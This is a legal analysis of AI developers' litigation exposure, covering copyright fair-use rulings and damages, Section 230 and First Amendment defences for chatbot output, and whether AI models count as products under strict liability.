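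The decision also leaves the main questions about generative AI open. ROSS's system could not write, so it could not dilute a market with new works, and the judges did not have to decide whether learning to produce new text is a transformative purpose. ROSS also had not built its training set from pirated books, although Brinsa notes that, to whatever extent good faith still matters, the court held some of ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw against it.

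### Two readings of *ROSS*

Groups on either side of the copyright debate responded within days. The Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, had filed a brief supporting ROSS. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. On this argument, nobody should own a sentence that states a legal point if the point can be stated in only a few ways.

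The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the court's reasoning as a threat to chatbot developers as well (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Other copyright lawyers expect claimants in the pending suits to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

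Madigan is right that the court's reasoning could apply to any model, because a judge can consider the purpose of the finished product as well as the training step, as the court did in *ROSS*. But the result would depend on the product. A chatbot that helps a programmer fix code serves a very different purpose from the novels in its training data, while one that answers questions about this morning's news does much the same job as a newspaper. Applied to generative models, the method in *ROSS* could therefore help news publishers considerably and novelists much less.

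Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out two other differences. Headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed with their owner more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the owners of the works they used. The low creativity should have helped ROSS and the direct competition should have hurt it, so a developer that copied novels would start in a worse position than ROSS on the second factor and a better one on the fourth.

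The ruling binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, where many AI developers are incorporated. A developer sued there could ask to move the case or argue that the precedent doesn't apply to its facts, but it would have to address *ROSS* either way. ROSS has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if it first asked the Third Circuit to rehear the case.

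### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major ruling on generative AI will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, a dozen such cases were combined before Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. As of mid-November, he had not ruled.

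Microsoft argues that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news articles was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI says that its models learn from works without reproducing them. In October, the news publishers filed a brief opposing summary judgment for both companies, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

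The publishers object to retrieval as well as training. In retrieval, a chatbot looks up an article when a user asks a question and uses it to write the answer. This copying happens after training, often on the day the story is published, and the answer may spare the user a visit to the newspaper's website. A judge could find that training is fair use but retrieval is not. The publishers also deny that they gave an implied licence, meaning permission inferred from their conduct. That dispute could depend on what each publisher did, so a ruling on one newspaper might not apply to another.

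The US Justice Department has sided with the developers, telling Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Its view does not bind him. OpenAI has since quoted 20 supporting briefs, including the government's, and several of them attack the dilution theory, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

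Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, and the list is good evidence that other companies think the question affects them too. Midjourney and Runway, which develop image and video generators, supported OpenAI, although the case concerns text. So did the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Record companies, music publishers and the unions for actors and screenwriters supported the claimants. OpenAI also had support from outside the technology industry, including from the American Library Association and the Authors Alliance. The law professors Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag supported neither party. According to Hendrix, a talent agency claimed to favour no outcome but argued that training licences are workable, which helps the claimants.

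Stein could rule for either side, or find that the evidence on market harm conflicts and leave the disputed facts to a jury. The losing side could appeal to the Second Circuit, which decided the Google Books and Texaco cases. An appeal normally has to wait for a final judgment, but the trial judge in *ROSS* certified the copyright and fair use questions for immediate review, and Stein could do the same.

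### Answers in other countries

Foreign courts apply different statutes, so their rulings do not change F_k for the US question, but they create separate shared factors for developers that operate in those markets.

EU law has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. It held that the lyrics stored in the weights were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

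A week earlier, the High Court in London took nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The judge then held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. She later let Getty appeal on that point. The rulings may conflict less than they appear to, because the two courts considered different models and different evidence of memorisation.

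In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether Google had infringed a press publisher's rights by training its chatbot or through the chatbot's answers. A ruling against Google would apply across the EU, but a company that trained its models elsewhere might still argue that EU copyright law doesn't govern the training.

### What a loss would cost

US copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The number of copies the defendant made of a work does not multiply the award, so training five models on one book does not make it five times larger.

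The table applies those amounts to 500,000 works and to the 10.8 million works that, according to Rijo, publishers assert in the OpenAI litigation. It also includes the average rate per book in the *Bartz* settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books.

| Amount per work | 500,000 works | 10.8 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (normal minimum) | $375 million | $8.1 billion |
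| About $3,100 (*Bartz* settlement) | $1.55 billion | $33.5 billion |
| $30,000 (normal maximum) | $15 billion | $324 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $75 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The last column greatly overstates what OpenAI and Microsoft are likely to owe. Owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered a work before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. The Copyright Act also counts all parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated a day's newspaper as a compilation, the owner might receive a single award for 200 articles.

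Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies but paid for fewer than half a million books, because many files were duplicates and the class action covered only books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration.

The settlement rate was about four times the normal minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair, and Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over pirated copies, where it would have started from a losing position on fair use. The rate is therefore a weak guide for developers that bought their books, although Mills describes the deal as a benchmark for those that train on unlicensed material. The settlement also released only past claims, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

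For most developers, the damages awarded per work are more uncertain than the chance of losing. Suppose a company trained on 500,000 eligible works and has a 30% chance of losing on fair use. Its expected liability is $112.5 million at the minimum award per work and $4.5 billion at the normal maximum. Doubling the chance of losing would double either figure, but the award per work can vary by a factor of 40 even if the infringement wasn't wilful.

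A developer that reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a good argument that it did not infringe wilfully, and the June 2025 rulings strengthen that argument for training. A Supreme Court ruling against fair use would weaken it for any developer that continued copying afterwards. Courts are therefore more likely to award the highest damages for copying after the law becomes clear, or for conduct that a company's own staff had warned was illegal.

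Courts can also order defendants to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies, which may hurt a developer more than paying damages. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, which it could do without giving up its models. But if a court found that a model itself was an infringing copy, as the Munich court did for nine songs, the developer might have to withdraw or retrain a product that earns far more than the damages.

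### One question or several

The six tests give different results for training and for the use of pirated copies.

| Test | Training on lawfully obtained copies | Keeping pirated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question open? | Yes, no appeals court has ruled on a generative model | Yes, Alsup and Chhabria disagreed |
| Do developers share the facts? | Most have trained on unlicensed work | Only those that used pirate collections |
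| How many courts must follow? | All of them, if the Supreme Court rules | The same |
| Does it reach past conduct? | Yes, within the three-year filing limit | Yes, within the same limit |
| How large are the damages? | Potentially billions of dollars | The same range, with wilfulness easier to prove |
| Can developers avoid it? | By licensing data for future models | By buying books in future |

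Whether developers may train on lawfully obtained copies is the more widely shared of the two questions. The piracy question affects fewer developers, and the amount each would owe depends partly on facts about that company, such as what its managers knew. Other ways of obtaining data raise further questions. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had bypassed technical barriers on their websites. US law treats such circumvention as a separate wrong, so a developer might be liable for it even if its training was fair use.

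In the market-harm dispute, an appeals court could decide, for every developer in its circuit, whether the law counts dilution as harm. If it does, courts would still need evidence on whether machine-written books have reduced sales of romance novels. That evidence would be much the same whichever developer the novelists sued, since readers buy machine-written books without caring which model produced them. But it would be of little use in cases about news, photographs or software, so even after a ruling that accepted dilution, developers could win against some groups of copyright owners and lose against others.

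Model outputs also vary between companies. A ruling that training is fair because the output contains no copied passages, as in *Bartz*, would protect a developer that filters out long quotations more than one whose model repeats song lyrics on request. Claims that a developer is liable for its users' copying fall under a separate doctrine, contributory infringement.

The damages at stake in these questions also overlap. Suppose two developers each trained on the same 500,000 registered books and could each owe $3,000 per book, up to $1.5 billion. The first bought its copies, so it is liable only if courts hold that training is not fair use. If the chance of that is 30%, its expected liability is $450 million. The second used pirated copies, so it could also be liable for the downloading, even if training is fair use. If there is a separate 60% chance that courts will hold the downloading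 unlawful, the second developer has a 28% chance of winning on both questions and owing nothing, so its expected liability is $1.08 billion.

A Supreme Court ruling that training is not fair use would raise each developer's expected liability to $1.5 billion, because the Copyright Act allows only one award per work. The increase would be $1.05 billion for the developer that bought its books and $420 million for the other, because the first developer's expected liability is lower before the ruling.

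## Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects generated output

The copyright suits are about what developers copied to build their models. Other claimants sue over what the models write, such as a false accusation of rape or a conversation that a family blames for a suicide. Two defences could protect the whole industry from these claims. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of someone else's content, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech.

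Relying on both Section 230 and the First Amendment is awkward for a developer, because Section 230 applies only if someone else provided the words, while the simplest First Amendment argument is that the words are the developer's own speech.

### What Section 230 requires

In the mid-1990s, an online service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, which gave it a reason to remove nothing. The Ninth Circuit recounts this history in an opinion of August 2026, available as FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Its main provision, subsection (c)(1), protects a defendant under three conditions:

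1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that covers almost any website or app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. "Another information content provider" supplied that information.

Section 230 defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same sentence, and a user's prompt doesn't by itself relieve the developer of responsibility.

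Read literally, "in part" could cover a website that corrects a user's spelling. Courts have avoided that result by asking whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory answers but was not responsible for what users chose to write in an open comment box.

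Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, including state injury claims. It has no effect on intellectual property law, so developers cannot use it as a defense in the copyright suits.

### Who provides a chatbot's words

Claimants argue that a chatbot's answer fails the third condition. A user who asks whether a politician has a criminal record supplies only the question. If the chatbot invents a conviction, the defamatory part of the answer came from the developer's model. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", as Reason reports.

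Developers can reply that a model only rearranges what other people supplied, since users write the prompts and millions of people wrote the training data. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist suing Google over its chatbot, anticipated this "remix" argument in the Daily Journal. The lawyer answered that people value generative AI because it produces new text, and that a chatbot that only copied and pasted would add nothing to an ordinary search.

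A more inventive reply is that the chatbot itself is the other content provider. But the definition covers a "person or entity", and a model that a company owns and runs is hard to describe as an entity separate from the company. According to Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh has also pointed out that protecting a developer from libel claims over generated text would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Someone defamed in a forum post can sue the person who wrote it.

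The remix argument becomes more plausible as the output gets closer to its source:

| Output | Origin of the harmful part | Likely effect of Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Search result that quotes a false news story | The newspaper | Protects the search engine |
| Summary that repeats a reviewer's false claim | The reviewer, in the model's words | Uncertain |
| Summary that adds a false claim | The model | Probably no protection |
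| Advertisement that a model expands from a user's idea | The user and the model | No protection in one early ruling |
| Invented conviction or medical dose | The model | Probably no protection |

Section 230 can protect even automated editing if the words come from elsewhere. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result joined fragments of two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, so a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a case he had nothing to do with. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened and displayed another site's text.

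The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) lists summaries of user reviews among the cases courts have yet to resolve. A summary may contain no sentence that any reviewer wrote. But if a libelous allegation in the summary came from a reviewer, the service can argue that its rewording did not contribute materially to the libel.

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco ruled on the same day in two very similar cases about scammers who used Facebook advertisements to promote Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and produced accompanying images. Seeborg refused to dismiss their case under Section 230 because language the tool added was "still the creation of Meta", even if the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithm had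 spread the advertisements, and Section 230 barred their claim.

The law professor Goldman (2026) suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 covers text a model repeats verbatim but not text it newly creates. Another law professor, Tushnet (2026), thinks the ruling should worry company boards, as she writes in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. But Judge Seeborg assumed the investors' allegations were true, and his is only a trial court's ruling.

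Three months later, the investors lost too. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, this was really a securities fraud case, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Goldman notes that claimants in the Ninth Circuit often find that the arguments they use to avoid Section 230 defeat the rest of their case. A developer whose Section 230 defence fails is therefore more likely to have to pay, but not certain to.

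### Publishing decisions and design decisions

Claimants can also contest the second condition by suing over how a company designed its service instead of what it published. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and many users believed the company would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Three young men died when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have made its product safer without changing anything its users posted.

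The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of it to her. Henson explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that the judges relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's selection of posts as its own expression. They concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not apply to it.

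Other courts disagree. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits have protected recommendation algorithms. A New York appeals court did the same in 2025, warning that the alternative would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Rohingya women who blamed Facebook's algorithms for violence in Myanmar, but two of the three judges said they ruled for Meta only because precedent required it (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). All three urged the full court to reconsider that precedent (*What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*). The women asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

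This disagreement matters less to chatbot developers than it first appears. If a feed of other people's videos is the platform's own speech, a sentence composed by the company's model must be even more clearly the company's own. But a court that finds the feed protected by Section 230 could still decline to protect the sentence, because users wrote the posts in the feed but not the model's output.

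In the thousands of coordinated suits over social media addiction, judges have separated publishing from design feature by feature. The federal judge in California let claims over weak parental controls and age checks continue, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds. In the parallel state proceedings, Judge Carolyn Kuhl also distinguished publishing from design. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) lists beauty filters and engagement-maximising features among the design choices that remained open to challenge there. Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in April 2026 because the state's claims concerned how Instagram works, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

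The same approach suits many complaints about chatbots. A family can argue that a developer should have checked a child's age or ended a conversation after six hours, without relying on any particular sentence the chatbot produced. A claim that the chatbot should have avoided discussing suicide comes closer to treating the developer as a publisher. Even then, the developer would have to show that someone else provided the words. Section 230 blocks a claim only if the developer satisfies both conditions, so a claimant needs to defeat only one.

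### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on when a company can appeal a trial judge's rejection of its Section 230 defence. Meta and TikTok had appealed immediately after the federal judge in the addiction suits refused to dismiss many of the claims. They relied on an exception that lets defendants appeal before a final judgment if they have a right not to face trial.

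The three judges held that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained that when Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it says so plainly, as it did in a law protecting the makers of emergency medical products. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. According to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), the court therefore dismissed the appeals without deciding which features Section 230 protects, so more than 3,000 suits could continue.

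Meta had relied on the statute's sentence that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read it as ordinary preemption language that partly repeated the words around it. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, cites Jeff Kosseff, a historian of the statute, who says that its drafters added the sentence deliberately to prevent litigation. The digital rights group EFF objects that the full Ninth Circuit said in Roommates.com that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen answered that none of the court's earlier descriptions of an "immunity from suit" had resolved this question about appeals.

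A trial judge can still dismiss a suit at the start. The ruling matters when the judge refuses, because an appeals court then usually won't consider the defence until the company has paid for discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony) and a trial.

In a hypothetical case, a claimant would have an even chance of winning $4 million at trial, and the defendant company would spend $2 million on discovery and trial. An appeal would cost $200,000, with a 60% chance that the appeals court accepts the Section 230 defence.

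| | Immediate appeal | Appeal only after losing at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected legal costs | $1.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $1.8 million | $2.9 million |

Expected damages are the same either way, because the defence succeeds equally often. With an immediate appeal, the company pays $200,000 and has only a 40% chance of needing to spend the $2 million. Without one, it always spends the $2 million, and half the time it also pays for an appeal. It would therefore settle for anything below $2.9 million, which is $1.1 million more than it would pay if it could appeal immediately, even though the law on liability hasn't changed.

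The settlement would also depend on the claimant's costs, and thousands of coordinated suits share much of the discovery. But discovery can also uncover internal emails that strengthen other claims, and a trial could end in a very large verdict. Meta said that the states in the first federal trial wanted more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The trial was due to start nine days after the ruling.

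The ruling does not cover state courts, which set their own rules on appeals, and Massachusetts allowed Meta an immediate one.

### Whether developers use the defence

So far, developers have rarely relied on Section 230 to protect a chatbot's output. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Section 230 was not among the three grounds on which Google asked a Delaware judge to dismiss the suit. OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia in 2025 on ordinary defamation law. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that most early suits over conversational AI have proceeded without Section 230.

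Sources disagree about whether Character.AI claimed Section 230 protection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. A researcher who worked on the case told Fortune (2025) that it had not, while Semafor reported that the company's lawyers had tried. Semafor also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that Section 230 was not "even the right framework" for his company's product.

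OpenAI has since argued anyway that Section 230 blocks claims against it, according to Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. It did so in response to a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Defendants usually list every defence they might want later, so the filing is weak evidence of how much OpenAI expects from this one.

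Developers have good reasons not to raise Section 230 as a defense. A defendant that can win on other grounds has little to gain from risking an appellate decision against the whole industry. The defense is also hard to reconcile with the copyright cases, where developers defend training by stressing that their models write new text. If a company argued that its chatbot merely rearranged other people's words, authors' lawyers would probably quote that statement in the copyright cases.

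As a result, the question may stay open longer than one would expect from the number of lawsuits. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that courts had still not decided it for new generative products.

Congress could settle the Section 230 question before the courts do. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have ended Section 230 protection against claims involving generative AI, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended. Under the Supreme Court's *Landgraf* decision, such a law would normally apply only to later conduct, whereas a court ruling that Section 230 never covered generated text would also affect past conversations.

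### Whether generated text is protected speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from the government, but it also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. To use this defense, a developer first has to show that a chatbot's output is speech.

Hilbert describes the scholars Austin and Levy's argument that people speak only when they know what they are saying. Engineers who train a model cannot know which words it will produce for a particular user, so on this view the output is not their speech. Developers can answer that they choose the training data and instructions that shape the output, much as a newspaper's owner can set its editorial position without reading every article.

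AI developers can also rely on the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A chatbot's users might likewise have a right to read its answers even if nobody counts as the speaker. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) told the *Garcia* court that AI has become a pervasive tool for communication and finding information. If AI output had no First Amendment protection, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise the governor.

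Character.AI made similar arguments in *Garcia*. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected expression. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Claims Journal, 2025), and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage".

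Conway left open the possibility of reconsidering after hearing evidence, so she did not rule as firmly against free-speech rights for chatbots as headlines suggested. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

### What protection would change

Even if courts decide that generated text is speech, many claims could survive, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech equally. A public figure can sue for defamation, for example, but has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind, but a model can invent an accusation without any employee knowing about it.

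In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings, and that the company's efforts to reduce such errors showed neither negligence nor actual malice.

Starbuck's case against Google has gone better so far, surviving a motion to dismiss. Judge Adams's opinion denying the motion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), lists 22 sets of allegedly false statements from August to October 2025, including that Starbuck had shot a man and sexually assaulted a minor. Starbuck says he had already sent Google's legal department two warnings. If the right employees read them and did nothing, he may be able to show that Google knew its chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him.

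Starbuck also relies on chatbot output that put the number of users who had received false claims about him at 2,843,917. Google argued that he could not rely on that number while accusing the chatbot of constant falsehood. Judge Meghan Adams let him use it for now, because Delaware allows a suit to continue if success is merely possible. Her decision does not settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for this motion only.

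Every developer's model sometimes invents accusations, but after a complaint, a developer's legal risk can depend on its own response. A developer that corrects the accusations promptly is in a better position than one that ignores the victim's letters.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are a harder test of the First Amendment. The family of a man who died sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). PBS reports that the family's complaint alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built safeguards to alert someone who could involve the police. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) notes that the family also argued in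 advance that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT.

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State University shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the shooting replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

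Her complaint about safeguards is easier to defend against a free-speech argument than a complaint about ChatGPT's answers. A duty to alert someone concerns what OpenAI did with information it received, so a court could impose it without punishing speech. If the case depends on the answers themselves, the nearest precedent may be a 1997 Fourth Circuit decision about a manual for contract killers. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the manual's publisher from a suit by the families of three murder victims, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and information such as a student union's busiest hours also has innocent uses.

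### How much a ruling would change expected liability

Both defences rest on federal law, even when the claim itself arises under state law.

| Test | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question open? | Yes, especially for summaries | Yes, *Garcia* left it undecided |
| Do developers share the facts? | Most chatbots write new text, but some products stay closer to their sources | Mostly, although knowledge of a particular harm varies |
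| How many courts must follow? | All of them, if the Supreme Court rules | The same |
| Does it reach past conduct? | Yes, within filing deadlines | The same |
| How large are the damages? | They depend on the injury, with no fixed sum per answer | The same |
| Can developers avoid it? | Partly, by quoting sources directly | Partly, with warnings and prompt corrections |

Most of the lawyers who have commented expect that Section 230 will not protect text that a model invents. They include Cox, who helped write the law, and Volokh, who discusses the *Starbuck* case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Nobody has put a probability on that expectation, but the factor model shows why it matters. The table assumes a developer whose expected liability is $1 billion higher if the Section 230 defence fails than if it succeeds, and excludes the developer's other liability.

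| Chance that the defence fails | Expected liability before the ruling | Change if it fails | Change if it succeeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | +$500 million | −$500 million | $500 million |
| 90% | $900 million | +$100 million | −$900 million | $300 million |

If informed observers put the chance of a ruling against developers at close to 90%, such a ruling would add relatively little to developers' expected liability. Insurers would still face a considerable shared risk, because the standard deviation would fall by less than half.

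The 90% figure would be too high for summaries and search answers, where the harmful statement may come from someone else. A ruling on those products could therefore cause a larger revision, and would affect a search company more than a developer of companion chatbots. An adverse ruling would raise a company's chance of losing each lawsuit, and might also increase the number of lawsuits by encouraging people who had assumed that Section 230 would stop them.

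Opinion on the First Amendment seems less settled and may change further. But a ruling that generated text is speech would probably reduce developers' liability less than a broad Section 230 victory would. The speech ruling would make some claims harder to prove, particularly those by public figures, but many complaints about missing age checks and safeguards would still fall under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

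## Whether an AI model is a product

Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually sue for both negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability can apply even to a careful developer, but only if a chatbot counts as a product, and developers say it doesn't.

In a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

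### What depends on the label

Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect and is stricter about some than others. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for it however careful its inspections were. This category fits AI models poorly, because every user of a model gets answers from the same weights. A claimant could argue that an answer departs from the intended design if it breaks the developer's published rules for the model. The developer would reply that it released exactly the model its training produced, so any fault lies in the design.

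A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. Under the 1998 volume of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, both depend on what was reasonable, much as negligence does. Some states have kept a stricter test. Florida's supreme court rejected the 1998 approach to design defects in a 2015 asbestos case, and California lets claimants choose between two tests. Many of the chatbot suits are in those two states.

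If a model is a product, strict liability also extends along the supply chain, from the makers of defective components to retailers. Claimants don't have to establish a separate duty of care, which can be the hardest part of a negligence suit for someone who never used the product.

### Tangible things and ideas

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also counts other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. A language model is also intangible, so the definition leaves room to argue either that it is a product or that it is not.

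A line of cases about ideas helps developers more. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms and ended up needing liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its text. Other judges have rejected similar claims over Dungeons & Dragons and over the video game Mortal Kombat, which a mother blamed for the stabbing of her son.

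The *Winter* court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. An AI model can resemble either the guide or a chart, depending on its use. A chatbot that tells someone which mushrooms are safe serves the same purpose as the book in *Winter*, while a model used to steer a car serves much the same purpose as a pilot's chart.

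Henson finds that courts long resisted calling algorithms products but have recently begun to reconsider. In a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, a Florida trial judge held in 2022 that the ride-hailing app was a product. The claimant said the app had distracted the driver, and did not complain about any idea it conveyed. Courts have disagreed about Uber's app. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, two California courts thought its main purpose was to provide a transport service, while a federal court applying California law called it a product.

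### *Garcia* and the suits that followed

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway discussed the Lyft decision. Sewell Setzer's mother objected to what Character.AI's chatbots had written to her son about sex and suicide, and this complaint seemed to be about ideas. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters behave like people.

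In May 2025 Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Under that reasoning, Conway's exception for ideas could exclude very little. Everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so a lawyer could restate almost any complaint about words as a complaint about design. Commentators disagree about what she decided. Hilbert cites *Garcia* as a decision that treated an entire chatbot as a product. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) describes the product question as still open after *Garcia*. The opinion supports a reading between these two, because Conway classified the app only for some claims and assumed that the mother's allegations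 were true.

Conway's ruling on Google may matter to more developers. She let the mother go ahead with a claim alleging that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and helped build it into the app. A component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration makes the finished product defective. Large developers sell access to their models to thousands of other businesses, and those that help customers build the model into an app could face the same argument.

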